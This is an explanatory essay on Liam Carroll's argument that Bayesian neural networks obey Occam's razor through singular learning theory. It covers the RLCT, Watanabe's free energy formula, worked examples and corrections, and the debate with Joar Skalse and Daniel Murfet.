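# Liam Carroll's argument that neural networks obey Occam's razor

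## The puzzle of generalisation and the measure of complexity Carroll uses

*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* is an essay that Liam Carroll, a mathematician based in Australia, published on the forum LessWrong in June 2023. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. Carroll argues that Bayesian learning with a neural network follows a version of this advice without being designed to, and that this helps explain why such networks predict well on data outside their training set. The argument rests on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years using algebraic geometry. The theory's central quantity is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), written λ, which replaces the number of parameters used in older statistics as the measure of a model's complexity.

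Carroll began working on the subject in his master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks, which he finished in 2021 at the University of Melbourne under the mathematician Daniel Murfet. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a sequence of five posts, explains the thesis for readers who don't know algebraic geometry. The essay on Occam's razor is the third post, after an overview and a post that defines the RLCT. The last two posts show that the theory applies to small networks and study abrupt changes in where their posterior concentrates. In the overview, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll describes Watanabe's core theorems as rigorously proven and their bearing on modern deep learning as "still speculative". He has since co-written papers on how small language models develop in stages. He works on AI safety at Gradient Institute, which says he uses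 the same theory to build tools for safety assurance.

### Networks that can memorise noise

A model generalises well when it does about as well on new data as on the data that trained it. The traditional worry is that a very flexible model will fit chance features of its sample along with the pattern, so a perfect fit is a warning sign. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain for philosophers the theorem behind this worry. The theorem uses the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly the class's ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data the training error of every model in the class is close to its true error, whatever distribution the data come from. A smaller capacity gives a tighter bound on the gap between the two errors.

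Large networks generalise well even where this guarantee is too loose to be useful. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this hard to ignore in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. An image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network again reached 100% in training, but it scored 85.75% on the test images. It did so without any of the usual methods for restraining complexity, and adding two of them, random cropping and weight decay, raised the test score only to 89.05%.

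The two unrestrained runs differ only in their labels. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the training method has to cover both, so it has to allow for the 90-point gap of the random-label run and cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the real-label run. Assuming that training can reach only a small part of what the architecture can express does not solve the problem, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a small reachable class could not have fitted the random labels. This leaves unexplained why training on real data arrives at one of the good perfect fits when so many bad ones exist.

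According to many recent explanations, neural networks generalise because training favours simple fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this tacitly shifts the notion of simplicity from classes of models to individual models. A theorem ties the simplicity of a class to generalisation, but they know of no such theorem for individual models. Carroll also looks for simplicity within a single class, but he can cite Watanabe's theorem, which ties λ to prediction error, at least for Bayesian learning.

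### The Bayesian setting

The data are n pairs of an input x and an output y, drawn independently from an unknown true distribution. Each parameter w is a list of d numbers, and the model assigns to it a probability density p(y | x, w) for the output given the input. For a neural network, Carroll uses a Gaussian density centred on the network's output. A prior density φ(w) describes how plausible each parameter is before the data are seen.

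The loss of a parameter is its average negative log-likelihood on the sample:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w).

With Gaussian noise of variance 1 this is half the mean squared error plus a constant. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over parameters after updating on the data:

p(w | data) = φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w)) dw.

The factor e^(−nL_n(w)) is the likelihood of the sample, and the free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. Restricting the integral Z_n to a region of parameters gives that region its own free energy. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 1, it holds about 2.7 times as much posterior probability, so comparing free energies shows which regions hold more of the posterior probability.

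The theory also needs the KL divergence K(w), though no practitioner can compute it. It is the average, over the true distribution, of the log of the ratio of the true density to the model's density. K(w) is zero when the model at w matches the true distribution and positive otherwise. As n grows, L_n(w) approaches K(w) plus a constant that does not depend on w, so K is in effect the loss landscape without sampling noise. Carroll calls the parameters with K(w) = 0 the true parameters.

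### The classical penalty for parameters

Statisticians have long approximated the free energy of well-behaved models with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). The derivation, which Carroll gives in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, shows exactly where the approximation fails for neural networks.

Let ŵ be the parameter with the lowest loss. The slope of L_n vanishes there, so near ŵ the loss is its minimum plus a quadratic term, ½(w − ŵ)ᵀ I (w − ŵ). For large n the matrix I is the Fisher information, which at a true parameter equals the matrix of second derivatives of K. Putting this into Z_n leaves a Gaussian integral, and its value is

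Z_n ≈ e^(−nL_n(ŵ)) φ(ŵ) (2π/n)^(d/2) (det I)^(−1/2).

Taking minus the logarithm and dropping whatever stays bounded as n grows gives

BIC = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n.

The integral can fail. If det I = 0, the quadratic term is flat in some direction, so the Gaussian never decays along it and the formula divides by zero. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the penalty geometrically for the case where the integral converges. The posterior shrinks to a ball of radius about n^(−1/2) around the best parameter. That ball holds a share of the prior of order n^(−d/2), and minus the log of this share is (d/2) log n.

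Carroll illustrates the BIC with points from the curve y = x² plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. He fits four polynomials by least squares and compares their scores.

| Model | Parameters d | Loss L_n(ŵ) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.9668 | 63.09 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.9283 | 62.80 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.9280 | 64.83 |
| Degree 15 | 16 | 0.9243 | 87.22 |

The loss falls with each row of the table, but the quadratic has the lowest BIC. The scores correspond to n = 61. For the line, the loss term is 61 × 0.9668 = 58.97, and the two parameters add ½ log 61 ≈ 2.06 each, for a total of 63.09. The last row has a small error, because 87.22 is the score for 15 parameters, but a polynomial of degree 15 has 16 coefficients and would score 89.27.

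A less trivial error affects the quadratic's lead over the line, which is only 0.29. As a reader noted in the comments, Carroll writes the true distribution with variance 1, although the noise has variance 0.15², or 0.0225. The losses in the table also use variance 1. With the correct variance, every difference in loss grows about 44-fold, and the quadratic beats the line by roughly 102. Its lead over the cubic shrinks from 2.03 to a little over 1. The quadratic still ranks first, so the example makes its point, but the near-tie with the line is an artefact of the wrong variance.

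Carroll uses the example to show a limitation of the BIC. It compares classes of models, and the statistician has to supply the list of classes. Within a class, the penalty (d/2) log n is the same at every point, so the only way to lower the score is to fit the data better. Carroll claims that in a neural network the penalty varies from point to point within a single class, and that the comparison the statistician made by hand happens in the posterior.

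The BIC is only one part of classical theory. A reader of *DSLT 0* complained that contrasting singular learning theory with parameter counting is a bit of a strawman, since the older theory's capacity measures do not count parameters. That seems fair. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), a family with one parameter and infinite capacity. The BIC is still the natural comparison for Carroll, because Watanabe's result generalises it, but improving on the BIC does not by itself answer the rest of the classical literature.

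### Where neural networks differ

In a regular model, different parameters always give different distributions, and the Fisher information is non-degenerate everywhere. Linear regression is the standard example. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Failing only the first condition can be harmless. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights doesn't change a network's function, but the swapped parameter usually lies far from the original in a separate bowl, and the Gaussian integral still works in each bowl. The integral no longer works when equivalent parameters form a continuum. This can happen in a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ a_j σ(b_j x + c_j), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If a neuron has output weight a_j = 0, its input weight b_j and offset c_j can take any values without changing the function, because the network multiplies the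 neuron's output by zero. The Fisher information matrix then has a row of zeros for b_j, so its determinant is zero.

An obvious way to fix the BIC is to count only the parameter directions that change K. Suppose a model has two parameters and K(w₁, w₂) = w₁². Then w₂ has no effect on K, so the model effectively has one parameter, and the BIC is correct with a parameter count of 1 instead of 2. The same fix works, with a count of r, whenever K is a sum of r squares in suitable coordinates and is constant in the remaining directions.

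For a single parameter with K(w) = w⁴, the second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so the rule counts no effective parameters. That would be right if K were zero everywhere, but K is zero only at w = 0, so data still constrain w. A sample of size n confines w to within about n^(−1/4) of zero, compared with about n^(−1/2) when K(w) = w². The effective dimension should therefore be between 0 and 1.

### Measuring complexity by volume

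Watanabe's measure uses the volume of nearly correct parameters instead of derivatives. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the set where K(w) < ε. As ε approaches 0, V(ε) shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and the RLCT is the exponent.

For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, K < ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This set has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For K = w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the nearly true parameters take up 1% of the interval in the quadratic case and 10% in the quartic. A lower λ means that nearly true parameters are more plentiful. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective dimension, which is 1/2 for w⁴. In general, λ is a positive rational number no larger than d/2.

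The power law sometimes carries a logarithm. The full statement is

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where c is a constant and the whole number m is the multiplicity. Levine's example is K(a, b) = a²b² on the square from −1 to 1. This is, up to a constant factor, what the tiny network f(x) = a·b·x gives when the true function is zero: if a = 0 then b is free, and the other way round. The true parameters form a cross, and the area within tolerance ε is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The regular two-parameter loss a² + b² has λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001 the nearly true parameters fill about 5.6% of the square for a²b² and less than 0.01% for a² + b².

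λ is easy to find when K is a product of even powers of the coordinates. Each factor w_i^(2k) contributes the number 1/(2k), λ is the smallest of these numbers, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. Most losses do not have this form, so Watanabe uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. It guarantees that if K is analytic (locally equal to its power series), a change of variables can put it in this form near any singularity. The change of variables also stretches volume. If the stretching contributes a factor |u|^h alongside u^(2k), the number becomes (h + 1)/(2k).

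A reader of *DSLT 1* asked which substitution would do this for w₁² + w₂². Setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv works. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), the area is multiplied by |u|, and the rule gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, as it should. Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a realistic network.

The exponent λ describes what happens as the tolerance goes to zero, and constant factors can matter more at larger tolerances. In reply to a question about flatness, Carroll compared w²/10 with w⁴ and called the quartic much flatter close to the minimum. The two curves cross where the loss equals 0.01. The quartic does allow a wider range of w at tolerances below that, but the parabola allows a wider range above it, even though its λ is higher.

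K also depends on the true distribution, so the same network can have one RLCT λ when the truth is a simple function and another when it is complicated. Each minimum of K also has its own local RLCT, because the volume can be measured around any chosen minimum. The complexity penalty can therefore differ between regions of one model.

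## What the free energy formula says the posterior prefers

In Watanabe's free energy formula, the RLCT λ takes the place that d/2 has in the BIC. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states it as

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The parameter w₀ minimises the expected loss L(w), the average of L_n(w) over all possible samples. It generally differs from the ŵ of the BIC, which minimises the loss on the observed sample. O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the third term vanishes and the formula agrees with the BIC up to bounded terms.

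Carroll's argument needs the local version, which applies to a region W_α of parameter space:

F_n(W_α) = nL_n(w_α) + λ_α log n − (m_α − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here w_α is a best parameter within the region, and λ_α is the smallest local RLCT among the region's best parameters. The probabilities of separate regions add, so e^(−F_n) for the whole model is the sum of e^(−F_n(W_α)) over the regions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains that the region with the lowest free energy dominates this sum.

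### From volume to λ log n

Leave sampling noise aside at first, and let K(w) be the expected loss above that of w₀. This is the KL divergence whenever the model can represent the truth. The normalising integral becomes

Z_n ≈ e^(−nL_n(w₀)) ∫ φ(w) e^(−nK(w)) dw.

The factor e^(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n, and close to 0 where K is far above it. The integral is therefore roughly the prior volume of the set where K < 1/n. By the volume law that defines λ, this volume is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. Evaluating the integral exactly, instead of cutting it off at K = 1/n, only multiplies the volume estimate by Γ(λ + 1), where Γ is the gamma function.

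A real sample adds noise to K. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes the noisy version as

K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n(w) has mean zero. In the part of parameter space that matters, K is about 1/n, so the noise term is also about 1/n. Multiplied by n, it has constant size and goes into the O_p(1). This only works if ξ_n stays bounded, and at the optimal parameters its definition has the form 0/0. The change of variables that Hironaka's theorem supplies removes this problem as well, provided that the theory's conditions hold.

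### The conditions and what they leave out

The parameter w₀ has to lie in the interior of the region. Suppose a region with one parameter u runs from 0 to 1 and K(u) = u. The lowest point, u = 0, is on the boundary. The volume within tolerance ε is ε, so λ = 1, which is greater than d/2 = 1/2. Dividing a parameter space into regions can create such false minima if a boundary is on a slope.

The prior has to be positive around the optimal parameters. Carroll told a reader that the prior is irrelevant in the limit of large n so long as it meets the theory's regularity conditions, but some standard priors remove the effect. The Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2, the value for a regular model. For example, suppose a one-parameter model predicts √2·w² with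 unit noise and the truth is 0, so the loss is K = w⁴. When the loss is w²ᵏ and the prior is proportional to |w|ʰ near zero, λ = (h + 1)/(2k). A uniform prior has h = 0, which gives λ = 1/4. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to |w|, which gives λ = 1/2, the regular value.

The condition of relatively finite variance is a more serious restriction. For a random data point, let f be the log of the ratio of the density at w₀ to the density at w. The mean of f is K(w), and the condition requires the mean of f² to be at most a constant multiple of K(w). This holds if the model can represent the truth exactly, or if the optimum is a single non-degenerate point. Watanabe says that for a singular model that cannot represent the truth, the condition fails in general and the free energy behaves differently. Networks trained on photographs or text are presumably usually models of this kind.

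It can fail when two different functions share the lowest expected loss. If w₀ gives one of them, the other has K = 0, but their densities still differ at individual data points, so the mean of f² is positive and exceeds every constant multiple of K. The total log-likelihoods of the two functions differ by a random amount of order √n, which for large n is far greater than any difference in λ log n. Random variation in the sample therefore determines which function the posterior prefers, whatever their RLCTs. Watanabe's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that all optimal parameters give the same distribution.

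The theory also requires the log-likelihood to be analytic in the parameters. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh satisfy this, but ReLU networks do not, because ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero and so has a kink there. In *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll expects the results to extend to such cases under suitable conditions, and the networks he studies later in the sequence use ReLU.

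Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) proved part of such an extension in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*. They assume that a ReLU network generated the data and that the model is a ReLU network at least as deep and wide. The expected free energy is then at most nS + λ_ReLU log n + C, where S is the entropy of the true distribution and C is a constant. If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the network that generated the data. For example, a true network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 1 output has 61 parameters, so λ_ReLU is 30.5 however many layers the model adds. This supports the claim that excess parameters can add very little to the free energy. However, Carroll's argument requires ranking regions of parameter space by free energy, and this result gives only an upper bound for the model as a whole.

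### A correction to Carroll's formula

*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* gives a slightly different expansion, with a random term U_n √(λ log n / 2) in place of the log log n term, where U_n has mean zero. A reader pointed out in the comments that this is the expansion of the WBIC (widely applicable Bayesian information criterion), not the free energy. Watanabe devised the WBIC to estimate the free energy. It is the average of nL_n(w) over a posterior softened by raising the likelihood to the power 1/log n, and a statistician can compute it by sampling without knowing λ or the true distribution.

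The WBIC agrees with the free energy only in the first two terms, nL_n(w₀) + λ log n. Carroll's conclusions use only those terms, so the correction doesn't change them. The difference can still be large at ordinary sample sizes. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) compares the two expansions, and the expected WBIC has no log log n term. For the loss a²b², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, λ log n is 4.6 at n = 10,000 and log log n is 2.2. The free energy subtracts the second from the first, so leaving it out nearly doubles the penalty.

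### Accuracy against complexity

Carroll concludes from the two leading terms that accuracy eventually outweighs the penalty as n grows, because nL_n grows in proportion to n and the penalty, λ log n, only in proportion to log n. A region whose best parameter has a higher expected loss than another region's therefore ends up with almost none of the posterior probability, however low its λ.

Among equally accurate regions, the one with the lowest RLCT, λ, has the highest posterior probability when n is large. If two such regions have RLCTs that differ by 1/4, the posterior odds in favor of the lower one grow like n^(1/4). Regions that contain true parameters are exactly equally accurate, because all true parameters give the same distribution and so have the same loss on every sample. The formula then compares different parameters for the same function.

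At finite n, a less accurate region can win if its λ is low enough. This case does compare different functions. Setting the two leading terms equal puts the change of leader where

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

For instance, if one region's λ is 100 lower than another's and its loss is 0.01 higher, the posterior prefers it until n reaches about 117,000. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this value of n the critical sample size and describe the process as internal model selection. They expect the posterior to move towards regions with lower loss and higher complexity as data accumulate, and report that it does so in a small network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression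 Transformers*, use the same tradeoff to explain why some transformers first learn a general solution and later a specialised one. Their transformers were not Bayesian learners, so the explanation also needs an argument connecting the posterior to training.

### Two wells of equal depth

Carroll illustrates the preference for low λ with a model that has one parameter, a uniform prior and the loss

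K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴.

K is zero at w = −1 and at w = 1, so both are true parameters. Write u for the distance from the nearer one. Close to −1, the second factor is about 16, so K ≈ 16u² and λ = 1/2. Close to 1, the first factor is about 4, so K ≈ 4u⁴ and λ = 1/4. Carroll compares the posterior to a ball with random kinetic energy, which spends more time in the flatter well, at w = 1. He also integrated the posterior numerically and found more of its mass there at every n he plotted.

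The following illustrative calculations are not Carroll's, but like his, they replace the noisy loss with K. The integral of e^(−16nu²) is about 0.44·n^(−1/2), and the integral of e^(−4nu⁴) is about 1.28·n^(−1/4). Dividing the second by the first gives odds of about 2.9·n^(1/4) in favour of the flat well, or 9 to 1 at n = 100 and 29 to 1 at n = 10,000. The formula's two leading terms give only the n^(1/4), and the factor of 2.9 comes from the O_p(1) term.

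These odds count all the posterior probability in each well. A reader asked Carroll whether one could choose a region containing every singularity, which would always win. Carroll agreed, but said the comparison would then be uninteresting. The regions have to be small, and he says their exact size doesn't matter. That is true in the limit of large n, but at n = 100 an interval of radius 0.1 around w = 1 contains only about half of the flat well's posterior probability, and the odds fall from 9:1 to about 4.5:1. By n = 10,000 the same interval contains more than 99% of it.

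### Raising the flatter well

Carroll's other example raises the floor of the flat well, so that its best parameter no longer matches the truth. If the floor rises by 0.01, the odds for the flat well are about 2.9·n^(1/4)·e^(−0.01n). They climb to about 5 to 1 at n = 25 and are still 3.4 to 1 at n = 100, but at n = 1,000 the odds favor the sharp well by more than 1,000 to 1.

With only the two leading terms, the posterior begins to prefer the sharp well near n = 120. Including the constants moves this to about n = 244, so the bounded remainder, which the formula treats as negligible, roughly doubles the critical sample size. Its influence fades slowly as n grows. If the floor is raised by only 0.001, the two estimates are about 1,890 and 3,070. Carroll concedes that the formulas approximate this example poorly at low n, and offers it to illustrate the concept.

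Noise matters here too, because the two wells now represent different functions. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and a gap of 0.01 in expected loss, the log-likelihood ratio has a variance of about 0.02 per data point. At n = 244, the total ratio has a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The sample size at which the posterior starts to favor the sharp well would therefore vary widely from one dataset to the next.

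### From free energy to prediction error

The link to generalisation comes from an exact identity. A Bayesian learner predicts a new output by averaging the model's densities over the posterior:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw.

Writing the posterior out in full turns this average into Z_{n+1}/Z_n, where Z_{n+1} includes the new point. Minus its logarithm, which is the loss on the new point, is F_{n+1} − F_n. The Bayes generalisation loss G_n is the expected loss on a new point, so averaging over samples gives

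E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n].

One more data point raises nL(w₀) by L(w₀) and λ log n by about λ/n. The log log n term changes by an amount of order 1/(n log n), which is smaller. Hence

E[G_n] = L(w₀) + λ/n + o(1/n).

Watanabe derives the result from an expansion of the loss itself. Subtracting two asymptotic expansions would not prove it, because their remainders could differ by more than λ/n.

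A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500, so with 10,000 data points its expected loss is 0.05 above the best attainable. For a singular model with the same number of parameters and λ = 50, the excess is 0.005. The regular model would need 100,000 data points to do as well.

The gain depends on averaging over the posterior. Watanabe finds that, under a mild condition, the expected loss of the single best-fitting parameter ŵ is as far above L(w₀) as its training loss is below L_n(w₀). In a regular model that contains the truth, this distance averages d/(2n), the same as the Bayesian excess. In a singular model, according to Watanabe, it is much larger, so degeneracy hurts the best-fitting parameter even though it helps the Bayesian average. One commenter objected that the Bayes generalisation loss is not what people normally mean by generalisation. Carroll replied that the term is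 Watanabe's and that the connection to SGD remains open.

Carroll also writes that a singular model will always generalise better than a regular one with the same number of parameters. This assumes both have the same best loss L(w₀). In the example above, the singular model loses its advantage if its best loss is more than 0.045 higher than the regular model's.

The same assumption matters when comparing regions within one model. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) points out that complexity adds λ log n to the free energy but only λ to n times the generalisation loss, so minimising one does not minimise the other. The free energy is the sum of the losses from predicting each data point from the ones before it. A region that predicted well early on can therefore still have the lower total after another region has begun to predict better. This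 happens in the raised well example if we take the excess loss to be 0.01 + 0.25/n in the flat well and 0.5/n in the sharp one.

| n | Posterior odds, flat to sharp | Excess loss, flat well | Excess loss, sharp well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 |
| 244 | 1.0 | 0.0110 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0103 | 0.0005 |

The sharp well predicts better from n = 25 onwards, when the odds for the flat well stop rising. Between n = 25 and n = 244, most of the posterior probability lies in the flat well, which has the lower λ but predicts worse.

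## Whether a low RLCT means a simple function

The free energy formula shows that the posterior favours a low RLCT when accuracy is equal. This amounts to Occam's razor only if a low RLCT goes with a simple function and simple functions predict natural data well. Most of the dispute over *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* is about the first condition.

### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that this step follows from them. Many functions fit a limited dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of them over others. For a Bayesian learner, the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map, which assigns each parameter the function it computes, determine that bias. Because Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, Skalse concludes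 that they cannot explain why one model generalises well and another badly.

This is right about the general theorems, but λ in a particular model depends on the parameter-function map, because K does. *SLT for AI Safety*, a statement of the research programme by its supporters, describes the geometry of that map as part of the key to understanding deep learning. The theory has no general result on which functions have a low λ in a neural network.

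Skalse illustrates the objection with a model that has 15 parameters and computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the only data point, (1, 1). Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest RLCT, because one can change the parameters around it in many directions without changing the function, and that the learner is therefore biased towards a complicated solution. Daniel Murfet, Carroll's former supervisor, replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower RLCT, and the discussion did not settle the question.

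### Working out the example

The calculations in this part are not from the exchange. If every input is 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. The parameter θ₁ enters that sum directly, so the loss is quadratic in θ₁ around every perfect fit. The RLCT, λ, is therefore 1/2 at all of them and does not distinguish x⁴ from the constant.

When the inputs vary enough to identify all five coefficients, K behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients near the truth, whichever of the two functions is true. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their contributions to λ add up. A coefficient whose true value is 1 contributes 1/2, because requiring the product to equal 1 removes one degree of freedom. A coefficient whose true value is 0 gives a term such as θ₂²θ₃², which also contributes 1/2. Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2, the same as an ordinary quartic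 with five free coefficients, so the ten extra parameters don't increase λ.

The two functions differ only in their multiplicity m. A zero coefficient that is a product of k parameters adds k − 1 to m − 1, so m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴. The constant's free energy is therefore lower by 4 log log n, or about 8.9 at n = 10,000. Skalse counted the freedom that θ₁₁ to θ₁₅ have when their product must equal 1, but they have more freedom when it must equal 0. So the example fails, and if anything it supports the opposite conclusion.

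The objection itself survives, because a small change to the model produces what Skalse wanted. Let

f(x) = a³ + bx.

The constant 1 requires a = 1 and b = 0. Near a = 1, a³ is approximately linear in a, so each parameter contributes 1/2 and λ = 1. The function x requires a = 0 and b = 1. The squared error in the constant term is then a⁶, so a contributes only 1/6 and λ = 2/3. Most people would call the constant simpler, yet it has the higher RLCT. Cubing b instead of a reverses the order without changing which functions the model can compute. As Skalse remarked in the comments, it is a mistake to speak of a function as having a low RLCT, because the value depends on the model that represents it.

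The cube also matters when data are scarce. Suppose that a has a uniform prior from −2 to 2, b has a uniform prior over a much wider range, and every input so far is 1. The data then constrain only a³ + b. Since b can compensate for any a, the posterior for a stays uniform. The constant term a³ is within 0.1 of 0 on an interval of a with length 0.93, and within 0.1 of 1 on an interval with length 0.067. The posterior therefore gives functions close to x about 14 times as much probability as functions close to the constant function 1. This difference comes from the parameter-function map, and the RLCT does not reflect it because λ is 1/2 for both functions. The example supports Skalse's general point.

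More varied data soon outweigh this preference. If the truth is the constant 1, the noise has variance 1 and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, the log-likelihood of the function x is lower than that of the truth by n/6 on average. At n = 100 the gap is 16.7, and a λ lower by 1/3 offsets only 1.5 of it. Once differences in accuracy dominate, λ affects only the preference among parameters that agree on the data distribution, and these can still compute different functions on inputs that the distribution never produces.

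λ affects how fast the learner approaches a given truth, since the excess loss is about λ/n. In this model the excess is 0.67/n if the truth is x and 1/n if it is the constant. Skalse calls Watanabe's generalisation result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", arguing that it guarantees good predictions only relative to the model's own implicit prior. This slightly understates the result, because it holds for each fixed truth that meets the conditions. But the excess loss is low only if the model has a low λ for the truth, and the theorem does not show that this is the case for natural data.

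### What Murfet and Carroll replied

Murfet accepted that a learning machine could give x² a lower RLCT than the zero function. He argued that this does not refute the theory, because the RLCT was never meant to measure Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function on a fixed universal computer. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the function, while Murfet describes the RLCT as the number of bits needed to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model.

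Murfet then split generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when the BIC penalises every parameter. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, provided that someone justifies the large-n limit, the link from the posterior to SGD, and the condition of relatively finite variance. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He conceded that the current theory gives no deep reason for this. The only network-specific results he could list were RLCTs for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks and forthcoming work on deep linear networks. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and that the first question had never seemed very mysterious from a Bayesian point of view.

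Murfet still claims some progress on the harder question. For a single parameter drawn at random from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is roughly

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the best attainable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. To explain why networks do well on natural data, one then has to explain why L₀, λ and ν are low on such data. Skalse agreed that this is a real reduction, but expects more from studying the parameter-function map directly.

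Murfet and Skalse also disagreed about Carroll's title. Murfet defended it, arguing that networks obey Occam's razor as the essay formalises it because they obey the free energy formula. Skalse asked whether the polynomial model would then obey it too. It would, as would any model that meets Watanabe's conditions, so in this sense the title is true but doesn't distinguish neural networks from those other models. Murfet granted that readers could easily conclude more than the theory shows, and said he had met people who did.

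Carroll answered that the title was ambiguous enough, and that changing "obey" to "can obey" would have obscured the main point. Linear regression can also represent simpler functions, by setting its high-order coefficients to zero, but its posterior does not concentrate there. Carroll called Skalse's polynomial pathological and guessed that the RLCT and Kolmogorov complexity are reasonably correlated in practice, though he said he did not know enough about Kolmogorov complexity to say much more. His evidence was a small network, studied later in the sequence, whose posterior puts more probability on a solution with one active neuron than on one with two. Skalse agreed that the polynomial was artificial and that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but the two disagree about whether the theory explains the correlation.

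Another commenter sketched a reason to expect it. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and the model has four. The spare neuron can copy one of the others and share its output weight in any proportion, or it can have an output weight of zero and arbitrary input weights. This freedom lowers λ, and it disappears if the true function requires all four neurons. Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound for deep ReLU networks similarly limits λ to at most half the parameter count of the network that generated the data. Both are arguments that a small generating network leads to a low λ. The title's claim depends on the converse, but a function might have a low λ for an unrelated reason, as x does in the example with the cube.

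### Limited and unlimited data

Skalse's other main objection is that Watanabe's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where generalisation was never a mystery. The classical theorem for classes of finite capacity already covers that limit. The puzzle, for Skalse, is why a network with 500,000 parameters generalises from 50,000 images of handwritten digits when one would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to do badly. (A commenter noted that polynomial regression can also improve as one adds terms beyond the number needed for a perfect fit, so the contrast is less clean than it sounds.)

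The objection is fair to the theorems as proved, but λ/n gives the size of the leading error term for a particular truth, which the classical guarantee does not. That term can be far smaller than a bound that has to cover every distribution. In Murfet's view, the accuracy of λ/n at realistic n is an empirical matter that cannot be "settled at the blackboard". He reported being pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked at fairly low n in the toy model of superposition, and left open whether it is still useful for large language models.

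*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* is less hopeful, because in high-dimensional networks the error of the approximation at finite n could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. It also points out that the exact result requires an exact singularity. For example, in the one-parameter case K(w) = w⁴ + 0.01w², the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero, so λ is 1/2. But it dominates only where K is below about 0.0002, a scale the posterior does not resolve until n is in the thousands. Until then, the model behaves as though λ were 1/4. With a few hundred data points, the exact RLCT would therefore be misleading, but a volume measured at the right tolerance would not.

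### A bias in the prior over functions

Skalse's own explanation is that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a particular function f with probability roughly 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is the function's complexity in bits. Training resembles drawing at random from the parameters that fit the data, so it tends to find simple functions.

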